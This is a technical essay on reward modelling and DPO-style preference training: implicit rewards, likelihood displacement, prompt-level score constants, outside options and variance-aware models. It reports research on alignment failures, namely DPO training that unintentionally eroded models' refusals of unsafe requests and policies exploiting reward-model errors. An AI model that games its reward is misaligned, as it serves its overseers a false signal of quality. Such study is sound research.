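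Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the effective strength of the penalty. In the first table, doubling all the rewards moved the ideal policy further from the reference model, but it leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. If a prompt's rewards have a standard deviation of 5, a penalty of strength β on the normalised rewards acts roughly like a penalty of strength 5β on the original ones. The policy therefore stays closer to the reference model, relative to the differences in reward, on prompts where the rewards vary more.

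### The reward inside DPO

DPO starts from the rearranged formula above, r = β · ln(p*/q) + β · ln Z. The last term cancels when we subtract the reward of one answer from that of another to the same prompt, so DPO doesn't need Z, which nobody can compute for a real language model. The remaining term, β · ln(p/q), is the policy's implicit reward, which is positive when an answer has become more likely than it was under the reference model. DPO puts implicit rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the policy to fit the annotators' choices.

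In the example with three answers, the best policy has implicit rewards of 0.45, −0.55 and −1.55. These are the original rewards of 2, 1 and 0, each reduced by ln Z, which is 1.55. If the original rewards were 102, 101 and 100, ln Z would be 101.55 and the implicit rewards would be the same. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023), which extends DPO to several objectives, restates the general theorem that every group of equivalent reward functions has a member of this form. DPO thus sets the zero point by convention, as sports statisticians do when they make team strengths add up to 1.

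That argument assumes that the choices determine the reward gaps between all possible answers to a prompt. In practice, a typical dataset compares two.

### When both answers lose probability

Suppose the reference model gives the preferred and rejected answers a probability of 0.10 each. Training could move them to 0.20 and 0.10, or to 0.02 and 0.01. With β = 1, the difference in implicit reward is

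ln(0.20/0.10) − ln(0.10/0.10) = 0.693

in the first case and

ln(0.02/0.10) − ln(0.01/0.10) = 0.693

in the second. DPO's loss falls from 0.693 to 0.405 either way. In the first case all the other answers together go from 0.80 to 0.70, and in the second they rise to 0.97.

Requiring probabilities to add up to one doesn't fix the compared pair's total probability, because the other answers can absorb whatever the pair loses. In the comparison graph, the pair forms one connected part, and each answer that nobody compared is a separate part with its own free constant. Adding the same constant to every answer's reward doesn't change the best policy, but adding it only to the pair's rewards moves probability between the pair and the other answers.

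A policy can fit the comparisons perfectly and still earn less than the untrained reference model. In the example with answers A, B and C, the reference probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. However often people compare A with B, if they never look at C, the best policy, with probabilities of 0.784, 0.173 and 0.042, fits their choices perfectly. A policy with probabilities of 0.082, 0.018 and 0.900 fits them equally well, because A is still 4.5 times as likely as B. Its average reward is 0.18, compared with 1.74 for the best policy and 1.3 for the reference model. *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model* makes the general point that DPO's loss can have several minimisers, only one of which solves the RLHF problem. It proposes a different preference model that always has a unique best fit.

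### How often this happens, and why

Preferred answers do lose probability in real training runs. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and show that it can occur even in a very simple setting. They gave each model a statement and asked whether it agreed, with a single token as the answer. After some ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred token, they trained the model with DPO on one prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

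| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other forms of Yes |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes; another form of No |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Other forms of Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes and Yeah; other forms of No |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of Yes |
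| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No and Never; other forms of Sure |

Some of the falls in probability are harmless. When Llama's probability for "Yes" dropped to 0.03, tokens such as a lower-case "yes" became more likely, and a user would hardly notice. But training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" more likely, which reverses the meaning.

Razin and colleagues trace this to how a language model represents tokens. The model scores each token by taking the dot product of the token's vector and the model's internal state. A DPO step moves the state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the two vectors are similar, the subtraction cancels most of what they share, and moving in the remaining direction may raise a third token's score more than the preferred token's.

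A toy version has two coordinates, one for negation and one for how common the word is. Let "No" be (1, 0.5), "Never" (1.2, −0.5) and "Yes" (−1, 0.5). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−0.2, 1). One step in that direction raises the score of "No" by 0.3, lowers that of "Never" by 0.74 and raises that of "Yes" by 0.7. If the three tokens start with probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, five such steps lower "No" to 0.53 and raise "Yes" to 0.46. "No" is now about 3,000 times as likely as "Never", so the DPO loss has fallen at every step.

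For longer answers, Razin and colleagues used the model's internal states to measure how similar the two answers in a pair were. They sorted the pairs in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, by this measure and trained on groups of 512 pairs. The preferred answers' log-probabilities fell more in groups where the paired answers were more similar, and rose in the least similar groups. The amount of wording that differed between the answers did not predict the falls.

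In a second experiment, on safety, Razin and colleagues had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each write two answers to every prompt in a set of unsafe requests, and marked refusals as better than compliance. On more than 70 per cent of the prompts both answers were refusals, and they used a reward model to pick the better one. DPO training, meant only to encourage refusal, cut the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma and from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama. Rates fell by similar amounts on prompts held back for testing. The two refusals in a pair resemble "No" and "Never", and training lowered the probability of both.

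Both models are small by current standards. Razin and colleagues also note that DPO has often improved general instruction following, so the displacement may usually be harmless there. Switching to the squared loss that Azar and colleagues proposed did not remove the displacement in these experiments. That loss sets a finite target for the gap between two answers but no target for their level.

The logarithm also pulls probabilities down. If two answers both have a probability of 0.10, lowering the rejected one to 0.05 widens the gap in log probability by 0.69, while raising the preferred one to 0.15 widens it by only 0.41. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking DPO* that this imbalance grows as the rejected answer becomes rarer. They also point out that driving the rejected answer's probability to zero minimises the DPO loss as long as the preferred answer keeps some probability.

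### Repairs

The most direct fix is to add an ordinary fine-tuning term that raises the preferred answer's probability, but its weight is hard to choose. Cho and colleagues calculate that at common settings (β = 0.1 and a weight of 1), this term pushes the preferred answer up at least ten times as hard as DPO does, so training comes close to plain imitation of the preferred answers. If the weight is small, the original problem returns.

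Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025) describe the gap in *C-3DPO* as one equation for two unknown probabilities, and they add a second equation. One version keeps the product of the two probabilities at its reference value. In the example that started at 0.10 and 0.10, with a target ratio of two to one, the answers must then end at 0.141 and 0.071. They prove that with a constraint of this kind, the preferred answer's probability always rises and the rejected answer's always falls. In training, they penalize violations of the constraint instead of enforcing it exactly, so the guarantee holds only approximately.

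The second equation does not come from the annotators, though. Keeping the sum of the probabilities fixed instead would satisfy the same proof and give 0.133 and 0.067. Each convention produces a different policy, whereas a chess federation can move the zero of its rating scale without changing the predictions.

In *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, Guo, Li and Chen (2025) show that DPO's loss splits into two parts if it covers every possible pair of answers. The first part raises or lowers each answer's log-probability according to how often it wins. The second penalises differences in implicit reward between any two answers, regardless of which one people prefer. Because the second part needs no human judgements, a developer could apply it to all possible answers. Standard DPO applies it only to the labelled pairs, so the log-probabilities of both answers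 in a pair can rise or fall together without changing the loss.

Nobody can list every possible answer, so the PRO method groups all the unlabelled ones into a single item, whose probability is what remains after the labelled ones. For pairwise data, this gives the DPO loss plus an artificial tie between each labelled answer and that item. These ties connect parts of the comparison graph that had no comparisons between them.

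We can test this on the same example, with probabilities of 0.10 for each labelled answer and 0.80 for the lump, and β = 1. The PRO loss is 1.88 if these probabilities move to 0.20, 0.10 and 0.70, and 2.79 if they move to 0.02, 0.01 and 0.97, so, unlike DPO's loss, it distinguishes the two outcomes. Its only minimum is 1.73, at about 0.201, 0.044 and 0.755. Guo and colleagues prove that such a minimum always exists if the penalty is strong enough.

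In their experiments, they simplified the method further by setting the lump's implicit reward to zero. It was already nearly zero, because real answers are so improbable that the lump has a probability of almost 1 before and after training. This leaves a pull on each labelled answer towards its reference probability, which stops both answers' probabilities from falling together but relies on assumed ties. If an annotator picks the less bad of two poor answers, PRO still raises it relative to all the unlabelled answers, including the good ones.

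Guo and colleagues first trained Pythia-6.9B, an older open model, on a public set of comparisons. Under DPO, its answers grew much longer and, as judged by another model, beat the dataset's preferred answers less often. Length and win rate both stayed steady under PRO. They then trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback and reported each method's best result over several values of β. PRO scored 29.0 to DPO's 19.2 on a test of instruction following, and 6.06 to 5.52 on a conversation benchmark. The methods were within two points of each other on four other benchmarks.

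Razin and colleagues propose changing the data instead of the loss. When they kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the least similar answers, DPO raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Adding a fine-tuning term to the full dataset also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less. The loss was the same with and without filtering, so its form is unlikely to be the whole cause of the drop. The two accounts are compatible, because the loss allows both answers to become less likely, and their similarity largely determines whether they do. Filtering makes the harmful outcome less likely but doesn't rule it out, and it works only if enough dissimilar pairs exist. When they kept much more than 15 per cent of the pairs, refusals fell again.

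Methods that keep sampling from the policy have a further safeguard. If PPO or GRPO training moved most of the probability to answer C, most samples would be C, and their low reward would bring its probability back down. Pairs that the model wrote before training don't provide this check, because the dataset stays fixed while the policy changes, as it did when Razin and colleagues trained models on their own refusals. Tajwar and colleagues found that sampling during training helped most when the best answers were unlikely under the reference model. The safeguard depends on the reward model scoring C correctly, even though no annotator compared C with another answer.

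## Can scores be compared across prompts and reward models?

To choose the best of several answers to one prompt, a developer needs only the differences between their scores. Other uses compare scores across prompts or reward models. A developer might score a large pool of training examples and keep the highest-scoring ones, or track the average reward to see whether a policy is improving. Some developers also take the lowest score from several reward models to protect against one model's mistakes. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt don't determine the constant added to all of that prompt's scores, and the results of these other uses can depend on it.

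Suppose answers A and B to one prompt have true qualities of 4 and 3, and answers C and D to another prompt have true qualities of 2 and 1. Two reward models reproduce the gap of 1 within each pair, so they fit the comparisons equally well. But the second model's scores are 4 too low for the first prompt and 3 too high for the second.

| Answer | Prompt | True quality | Model 1 | Model 2 | Lower of the two scores |
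|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | First | 3 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| C | Second | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| D | Second | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

A developer who keeps the two highest-scoring answers gets A and B with model 1, but C and D with model 2. Ranking each answer by the lower of its two scores also selects C and D. Now suppose the developer tests an early policy on the second prompt, where it gives C and D equally often, and a later policy on the first prompt, where it gives A and B equally often. The average reward rises from 1.5 to 3.5 under model 1 and falls from 4.5 to −0.5 under model 2.

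Testing both policies on both prompts solves this last problem. If the early policy gives B and D and the later one gives A and C, the average rises by exactly 1 with either model. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tested five small language models on different mixes of prompts, using twenty different assignments. The ranking by average reward differed from the ranking on all the prompts in 0 to 12 of the twenty assignments, depending on the reward model. Arbitrary constants may not be the only cause, since some prompts are harder than others.

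### Combining several reward models

Policies can earn high rewards by exploiting a reward model's errors. If several reward models make different errors, the median or minimum of their scores should be harder to exploit. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that the median and minimum are meaningless if the models' scores for the same prompt include different additive constants.

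Suppose two models each give a good answer a score of 2. A flawed answer gets 3 from the first model, which misses the flaw, and 0 from the second. Taking the minimum correctly ranks the good answer higher, by 2 to 0. If we subtract 10 from all the first model's scores for this prompt, they become −8 for the good answer and −7 for the flawed one. These are now the minimum scores, so the flawed answer wins. The good answer has the higher average both before the change (2 to 1.5) and after it (−3 to −3.5).

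To fix the constants, Eisenstein and colleagues added a penalty to the Bradley–Terry loss for each training pair:

η × (r(x, preferred response) + r(x, rejected response))²

Here η is a small positive number. If the scores can move freely, the penalty pulls the two rewards in a pair to opposite values without changing the gap. In the table above, both models would then give 0.5 to A and C and −0.5 to B and D. The models would agree, but C would score as high as A even though its true quality is 2 points lower. Using the penalty amounts to assuming that pairs are equally good on average for every prompt. This gives the models a common zero for each prompt, which is enough to combine their scores for answers to that prompt but doesn't help in choosing between answers to different prompts.

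Eisenstein and colleagues then tested how much combining reward models helps. They pretrained five T5 language models, identical except for the random seed, at each of three sizes, and trained five reward models from each. At the largest size, the reward models predicted held-out judgements of Reddit summaries with an average accuracy of 71.4 per cent and a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But two models from different pretraining runs disagreed about which of 16 summaries was best more than half the time.

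When the researchers used the average of five such models to choose among sampled summaries, the chosen summaries beat those of the original policy 90 per cent of the time, compared with 87.3 per cent for five models from the same pretraining run and 85.3 per cent for a single model. A larger reward model trained on the same data judged the summaries and may have shared some of the smaller models' errors, but another language model, PaLM 2, also favoured the combinations. The average usually did about as well as the more cautious rules or better, and the minimum generally did worse. The best results therefore didn't depend much on fixing the constants, because the average ranks answers to one prompt in the same order whatever the constants are.

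Combining reward models does not help when they all make the same mistake. After a policy was trained for helpfulness with a combined reward, about half of its answers contained lists, compared with about 8 per cent of the answers in the training data. Summaries also doubled in length.

### Selecting answers from a mixed pool

A trained network's prompt constants aren't random, although in theory they could be anything. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski propose a method called *Poolwise* to measure how useful they are. It pools answers to many prompts, keeps a fixed fraction with the highest scores, and averages an independent measure of their quality. It reports accuracy within prompts separately. The main pool contained four answers to each of 378 prompts from HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2, with helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4. The researchers kept the top 30 per cent, or 454 answers.

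They tested six reward models with seven to eight billion parameters. The answers chosen by the three models trained on comparisons (two Skywork models and Tulu 3) had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.27, while those chosen by the three trained on ratings (ArmoRM, URM and DPA) averaged 3.28 to 3.33. Random selection would give 2.83, and choosing by the human ratings would give 3.73. The small difference between the two groups is weak evidence for training on ratings, because ArmoRM and DPA had trained on HelpSteer data.

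A reward model can beat random selection just by picking the better answers to each prompt. To isolate the effect of the prompt levels, the researchers had two small language models write twelve more answers to each prompt, then subtracted the average score of these answers from the score of every answer to that prompt in the pool. This leaves the order within each prompt unchanged. The average rating of the selected answers fell for all six reward models, by 0.15 to 0.33 for those trained on comparisons and by 0.07 to 0.15 for those trained on ratings. If the levels were only noise, removing them should have raised it. With one Skywork model, half of the selected answers changed, and the new ones had an average rating of 2.65, compared with 3.31 for those they replaced, which accounts for the fall of 0.33.

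The models trained on comparisons had learned something about how highly people rate the answers to each prompt on average, although their training did not require it. This is probably because the network applies the same weights to every prompt. A feature that helps an answer beat another answer to the same prompt, such as completeness, may also distinguish good answers to one prompt from poor answers to another. The model needs to see the prompt to do this. The correlation between a model's average score for a prompt and the average human rating was between 0.40 and 0.58, but it fell to between −0.03 and 0.15 when the researchers replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction.

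Subtracting the levels also made selection worse for two Claude models that rated the answers, and for all six reward models on a test of following instructions. On a set of news summaries, it made selection clearly worse for four of the six. But the levels help only if quality differs between prompts, as it does in HelpSteer, where 26 per cent of the variation in ratings lies between prompts. If average answer quality were the same for every prompt, any differences in level would be errors.

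Scores don't have a fixed meaning even when their levels are useful. For five of the six models, a cutoff that kept 30 per cent of the answers in one half of HelpSteer kept 46 to 60 per cent of those in HelpSteer2. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also did not find that better selection produced better language models. They trained policies on data chosen with and without the levels, and both kinds won only 50 to 51 per cent of comparisons against the starting model. The AI judges' verdicts often changed with the order of the answers, so this test could easily have missed a real benefit.

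### Why ratings constrain the level

Regression on ratings minimises a squared error that, unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, changes when all the scores for a prompt shift by a constant. For two answers to the same prompt, let e₁ and e₂ be the errors, meaning score minus rating. Their average squared error splits into two parts:

(e₁² + e₂²)/2 = ((e₁ − e₂)/2)² + ((e₁ + e₂)/2)²

The first part depends only on the gap between the scores, and the second only on their average, so adding the same constant to both scores changes only the second part.

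Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested the second part of the loss by training small Qwen3 models on ratings in three ways. One version used the correct average rating for each prompt, another shuffled these averages between prompts, and the third left out the second part. All three learned from the same gaps. The researchers trained on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts with four answers each, then kept the top 30 per cent of the answers to 1,123 other prompts. The table gives averages over five runs.

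| Model size | Training target for the prompt level | Average rating of selected answers | Accuracy within prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | Correct | 3.345 | 75.3% |
| 1.7 billion | Shuffled | 3.234 | 74.7% |
| 1.7 billion | None | 3.226 | 76.1% |
| 0.6 billion | Correct | 3.297 | 73.4% |
| 0.6 billion | Shuffled | 3.175 | 73.7% |
| 0.6 billion | None | 3.202 | 74.2% |

At both sizes, the version with no target for the level was the most accurate within prompts, yet it selected lower-rated answers than the version with the correct target. A developer who chose between them by accuracy within prompts would pick the wrong one for this job. The difference in ratings was modest, however. Even without a target, the models achieved most of the improvement over random selection, which would have given 2.85.

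A second experiment used pairs of answers from HelpSteer2 and included a Bradley–Terry model. At the larger size, the selected answers had an average rating of 3.22 with the correct levels, 3.16 with no target for the level, and 3.04 with Bradley–Terry. The missing level therefore seems to explain only about a third of Bradley–Terry's disadvantage. The rest may be because Bradley–Terry training did not use the sizes of the gaps, or because the training settings differed.

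They also tried regression with a label of 1 for every preferred answer and 0 for every rejected one. This gives every pair the same average label, much like the penalty that Eisenstein and colleagues used. The selected answers had an average rating of 3.05, about the same as with Bradley–Terry, so a target for the level doesn't help much if it is the same for every prompt.

### Comparing answers to different prompts

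Annotators could also compare answers to different prompts, which would link separate parts of the comparison graph. If A beats C 88 per cent of the time in the first example, the Bradley–Terry model with a noise scale of 1 puts A 2 points ahead of C. The scores of the four answers then share a single constant. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that the theory doesn't require both answers to have the same prompt.

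Sun and colleagues also argue that annotators should make fewer errors when comparing answers to different prompts. Two answers from the same model to the same prompt are often about equally good, so they are hard to tell apart. Suppose the quality of answers to each prompt follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and average answer quality varies across prompts by the same amount. With a noise scale of 1, annotators would pick the better answer in 72.5 per cent of pairs from the same prompt and 77.8 per cent of pairs from different prompts. Sun and colleagues prove a more general version of this result, but they assume that accuracy depends on the quality gap in the same way for both kinds of pair.

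Sun and colleagues used two Anthropic datasets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness, each with about 42,000 training prompts. Six language models wrote the answers. An existing reward model, with added noise, supplied 40,000 simulated judgements for each main test. They trained new reward models on these judgements, used them to pick the best of 500 answers to each test prompt, and scored the picks with the existing reward model.

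Reward models trained on pairs from different prompts picked better answers than those trained on pairs from the same prompt. The advantage was largest when the two answers to each prompt were similar. When the researchers used the two middle-ranked answers out of ten, training within prompts often produced reward models that were little use. When they used the best and worst of the ten, training within prompts worked well and comparisons across prompts helped less. Randomly chosen answers to the same prompt differed about as little as the middle-ranked ones, so the middle-ranked case is probably closer to ordinary practice.

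These results show that comparisons across prompts can improve choices within a prompt, but not that the learned prompt levels are correct, because picking the best of 500 answers to one prompt doesn't depend on that prompt's level. The 40,000 comparisons are also too few to link all the answers (two for each of about 42,000 prompts), so the levels still depend partly on how the network generalises.

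The experiments also don't show whether people can compare answers to different prompts. An annotator might have to decide whether a birthday poem is better than a correct answer about the South African president. This requires judging how well each answer serves its own prompt, which is close to rating both and comparing the ratings. The annotator might also favour the more important question or the harder task. In Savage's example, a boy found it easy to choose between two bicycles but hard to choose between a pony and a bicycle. If answers to different prompts are similarly hard to compare, the extra noise could cancel the benefit of larger gaps. A reward model doesn't have this difficulty, since it scores each answer separately and any two scores can be subtracted. But if it was trained only on comparisons within prompts, the difference between its scores on two prompts depends partly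 on the overall level of its scores for each prompt, which the training comparisons don't constrain.

### Bradley–Terry against regression

Developers had struggled to compare training on ratings with training on comparisons, because public datasets rarely had both for the same answers. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) provided both in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Their annotators rated two answers to each prompt, then said which was better and by how much. Usually three to five people judged each pair. The researchers removed pairs on which annotators disagreed widely or had no clear overall preference, leaving 7,118. They trained Bradley–Terry versions of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on these pairs and regression versions on the HelpSteer2 ratings.

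Wang and colleagues tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model must give the better of two answers to a prompt a higher score. The model trained by regression on the helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, and the ordinary Bradley–Terry model scored 91.5. A Bradley–Terry model that gave more weight to strong preferences scored 92.7, which they considered about equal to regression. Training with regression first and then weighted Bradley–Terry scored 93.7, higher than either method alone.

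Every RewardBench task compares answers to the same prompt, so we can't tell from these results which method sets the prompt levels better. The two methods produced very different scales. The regression scores usually stayed between 0 and 4, like the ratings. The best Bradley–Terry model started from a regression model, but after further training and a step that exaggerated the changes, its scores on RewardBench ran from −33.5 to 2.7. Wang and colleagues consider regression models the best choice for filtering training data because developers can apply a fixed cutoff to their scores. With a Bradley–Terry model, a developer can filter only by ranking answers to the same prompt. For RLHF, however, they consider Bradley–Terry models the most suitable because these were the most accurate.

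The comparisons contained information that the ratings lacked. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 per cent of cases. This may explain why using both kinds of data worked best. But the order of training matters to a developer who needs to compare scores across prompts, because once the model trains only on comparisons, the loss doesn't keep its scores at the levels it learned from the ratings.

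### Where raters put their zero

Ratings constrain the prompt levels, but the resulting levels can be wrong. In the study of aesthetic judgement from the first section, the most lenient annotator's average score was 1.35 points above the strictest annotator's. If the strictest annotator rated every answer to one prompt and the most lenient rated every answer to another, the second prompt's answers could score that much higher without being any better. A reward model trained on these ratings would learn the gap as a difference in quality. Comparisons avoid this error because an annotator's strictness cancels out.

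Averaging over several people reduces the error but doesn't remove it. If annotators' personal zeros vary with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the average zero of three randomly chosen annotators still has a standard deviation of 0.23. Developers can also subtract each annotator's average rating, which works well if everyone rates many randomly assigned prompts. But if one annotator gets mostly hard prompts with poor answers, the subtraction also removes a real difference in quality.

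The way a project collects ratings may matter too. Differences between prompts accounted for 26 per cent of the variation in HelpSteer but about zero in HelpSteer2. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski could not separate the possible causes, because the two datasets differ in their answers, raters and rating procedures. HelpSteer2's annotators rated two answers to the same prompt one after the other, so some may have used the scale mainly to show which was better. Such ratings would reveal little more about a prompt's level than comparisons do.

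## How can a model learn whether an answer is good enough?

Suppose a user asks who won a village election, and the language model has never seen the result. The developer samples four answers, each naming a different wrong person, and a reward model scores them 1.3, 0.9, 0.2 and −0.5. Best-of-N sampling, a common way to use a reward model, returns the highest-scoring of N answers, which here is the least bad of four wrong ones. The developer can't tell from the score of 1.3 that the answer is wrong. A score of −3.7 wouldn't show it either, because comparisons don't determine the prompt constant, the amount added to the score of every answer to the same prompt.

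A minimum score doesn't help, for the same reason. To decide whether to show any answer, the developer needs judgements in which people can reject every option.

### Letting people reject every answer

Economists who model which car a household buys also include the choice of buying none, which they call the outside option. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, apply this idea to reward models, using the discrete-choice model of the economist Daniel McFadden. An annotator sees one or more answers and either picks one or rejects them all. Rejection has a score s₀ and its own random noise, as if it were another answer. With the extreme-value noise that leads to Bradley–Terry, the probability of picking answer i is

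P(i) = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₀) + e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …)

Now measure each score from the score of rejection by writing Rᵢ = sᵢ − s₀, and divide the top and bottom by e^(s₀):

P(i) = e^(Rᵢ) / (1 + e^(R₁) + e^(R₂) + …)

P(reject) = 1 / (1 + e^(R₁) + e^(R₂) + …)

Dividing the first line by the second leaves e^(Rᵢ), so

Rᵢ = ln(P(i) / P(reject))

An answer's score, R, is the log-odds of choosing it over rejecting it. Adding 5 to every R would therefore change the predictions by making rejections much rarer.

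Suppose 100 people see answers A and B to one prompt. Sixty pick A, ten pick B and 30 reject both. A's score is ln(60/30) = 0.69 and B's is ln(10/30) = −1.10. On another prompt, 12 people pick C, two pick D and 86 reject both, so C scores −1.97 and D scores −3.76. The gap is 1.79 on both prompts because people pick A six times as often as B, and C six times as often as D, so comparisons alone would not distinguish the two prompts. With the rejections, we can infer that 67 per cent of people would accept A if they saw it alone, but only 12 per cent would accept C. A score of zero means that half would accept the answer.

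The model assumes that the noise on each answer is independent, which matters when people see many answers at once. If ten answers each score −2, the model predicts that people will reject any one shown alone 88 per cent of the time, but will reject all ten shown together only 42 per cent of the time. That is plausible if each answer might appeal to somebody for a different reason, but not if the ten are nearly identical. Rho and Lee accept the assumption as a tolerable approximation.

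### Stopping when an answer is good enough

Even with a meaningful zero, best-of-N sampling can fail on hard prompts because the reward model makes errors. Suppose every answer to a prompt is bad, and the reward model wrongly scores 5 per cent of such answers above zero. With one sample, the developer accepts a bad answer 5 per cent of the time. With 32 samples, at least one scores above zero 81 per cent of the time, so the developer accepts a bad answer that often. On easier prompts, more samples also make it more likely that a good answer wins.

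Rho and Lee tested this with simulated annotators. They trained Gemma 3 270M, a very small language model, to write positive film reviews, then prompted it with 12,000 negative IMDB reviews and sampled two texts for each. A sentiment classifier scored every text from −1 to 1, and rejecting both texts scored 0. The researchers added noise to all three scores and recorded the highest-scoring option as the annotator's choice. They trained a reward model on 10,000 of these choices and used it to select answers to new prompts. False acceptances, where the reward model approved a text that the classifier scored below zero, rose from 104 with one sample per prompt to 210 with 32. The average quality of the selected texts also rose.

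Their remedy is to sample in batches. The system draws 16 answers and stops if the best one scores above a threshold. Otherwise it draws 16 more and checks the best of all 32. If that answer also falls short, the system can return nothing or pass the request to a person.

The threshold can simply stay at zero, which favours speed. For reliability, it should rise with the number of samples. To set it, Rho and Lee sampled 150 answers to each of 500 prompts and used a statistical test to find the hard ones. With their settings, a prompt counts as hard if at most one of its 150 answers scores above zero. Let F(t) be the share of answers to hard prompts that score t or less. The best of N answers scores t or less with probability F(t)^N, so they choose the threshold t that satisfies

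F(t)^N = F(0)

The threshold is set so that the best of N answers to a hard prompt is no more likely to pass than a single answer would be with a threshold of zero. The resulting thresholds were 0.599 for 16 samples and 0.748 for 32. Because the reward model is used to identify the hard prompts, the procedure misses any prompt on which the model wrongly approves many bad answers.

| Method | False acceptances | Approved answers that were acceptable | Acceptable answers that were approved |
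|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 32, threshold of zero | 210 | 88.0% | 95.4% |
| Two batches of 16, rising threshold | 63 | 94.3% | 65.7% |
| Two batches of 16, threshold of zero | 225 | 87.0% | 95.4% |

The rising threshold cut false acceptances by 70 per cent, but it also rejected about a third of the acceptable answers. A developer can instead set the threshold at zero, which cut the average time by over 22 per cent, from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds, but led to slightly more false acceptances than before.

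All three rows depend on a reward model with a meaningful zero, so the 70 per cent reduction comes from the stricter threshold and doesn't measure the benefit of adding an outside option. The test was also narrow because it used no human judgments, its only aim was positive sentiment, and rejection had the same score for every prompt. Real annotators may score rejection differently from one prompt to another.

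### Keeping the rejections in the data

When annotators reject most answers, a developer may be tempted to balance the dataset by dropping some of the rejections. Rho and Lee warn against this, citing a 1977 result by Manski and Lerman. If option i makes up a share Q(i) of the original choices and H(i) of the altered dataset, its fitted score becomes

R′ᵢ = Rᵢ + ln(H(i)/Q(i)) − ln(H(0)/Q(0))

where 0 stands for rejection. Suppose annotators pick the first answer 20 per cent of the time, the second 20 per cent and neither 60 per cent, and the developer resamples the data until each share is a third. Every score then rises by ln(1.67) − ln(0.56) = 1.10. An answer that a third of people would accept, with a true score of −0.7, now scores 0.4 and passes. The order of the answers stays the same, so testing the model on pairs would not reveal the error. A developer who kept a record of the original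 shares could subtract the 1.10 again.

Deleting every rejection from the data removes the zero point that separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. HelpSteer2-Preference gave annotators the option "Neither response is valid" but, according to Rho and Lee, excluded those cases during data preparation.

Chatbot Arena has far more votes of this kind, because its users can vote that both answers are bad. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) report that such votes made up 17.0 per cent of about 1.8 million cast between May 2023 and August 2024. In fitting Bradley–Terry ratings, they count each one as half a win for each model, as they would a tie. That is reasonable for a ranking, but it gives two excellent answers and two useless ones the same result.

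Preference data can also include declining to answer as one of the responses compared. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) does this for legal questions. If the retrieved documents don't contain the answer, the labelling rule ranks declining above any attempt. If they do, it ranks any attempt, even a wrong one, above declining. A model trained on these pairs can learn when a question is answerable, but the score it gives to declining does not separate good attempts from bad ones.

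### Two thresholds instead of one

The outside option fixes the zero but not the noise scale, and it assumes the same noise for every answer. People may agree closely about one answer and split over another. A Gaussian reward model represents this by giving each answer a mean r and a spread s. The probability that A beats B then depends on

(r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)

As with a single noise scale, comparisons leave the zero and the unit of these numbers undetermined.

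Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, add two labels to each answer, which record whether its quality reaches a lower and an upper threshold. Under the normal curve, an answer reaches threshold t with probability Φ((r − t)/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Let the thresholds be 0 and 3, and suppose an answer reaches them with probabilities of 0.933 and 0.5. The corresponding normal deviates are 1.5 and 0, so

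(r − 0)/s = 1.5 and (r − 3)/s = 0

The second equation gives r = 3, and the first then gives s = 2. One threshold would not determine both values, because a probability of 0.933 at zero also fits a mean of 1.5 and a spread of 1, and a probability of 0.5 at 3 fits a mean of 3 with any spread.

The threshold values 0 and 3 are conventions. If we call the same thresholds 10 and 16, the answer has a mean of 16 and a spread of 4. The lower threshold fixes the zero, and the distance between the thresholds fixes the unit, provided that both thresholds mean the same thing for every answer. The two labels are enough to identify the mean and spread without comparisons, but comparisons provide additional data.

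In simulations with known means and spreads, the two-threshold model recovered both. Fang and colleagues then trained Llama models on datasets in which several judges had compared each pair. The table shows some RewardBench results, with ranges across the three sources of threshold labels.

| Training data and model size | Bradley–Terry | Gaussian, no thresholds | Gaussian, two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
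| MultiPref, 1 billion | 44.7% | 48.1% | 55.6–67.0% |
| MultiPref, 3 billion | 71.7% | 73.2% | 78.4–82.1% |
| MultiPref, 8 billion | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.7–83.1% |
| HelpSteer2, 8 billion | 87.1% | 88.2% | 87.6–88.8% |

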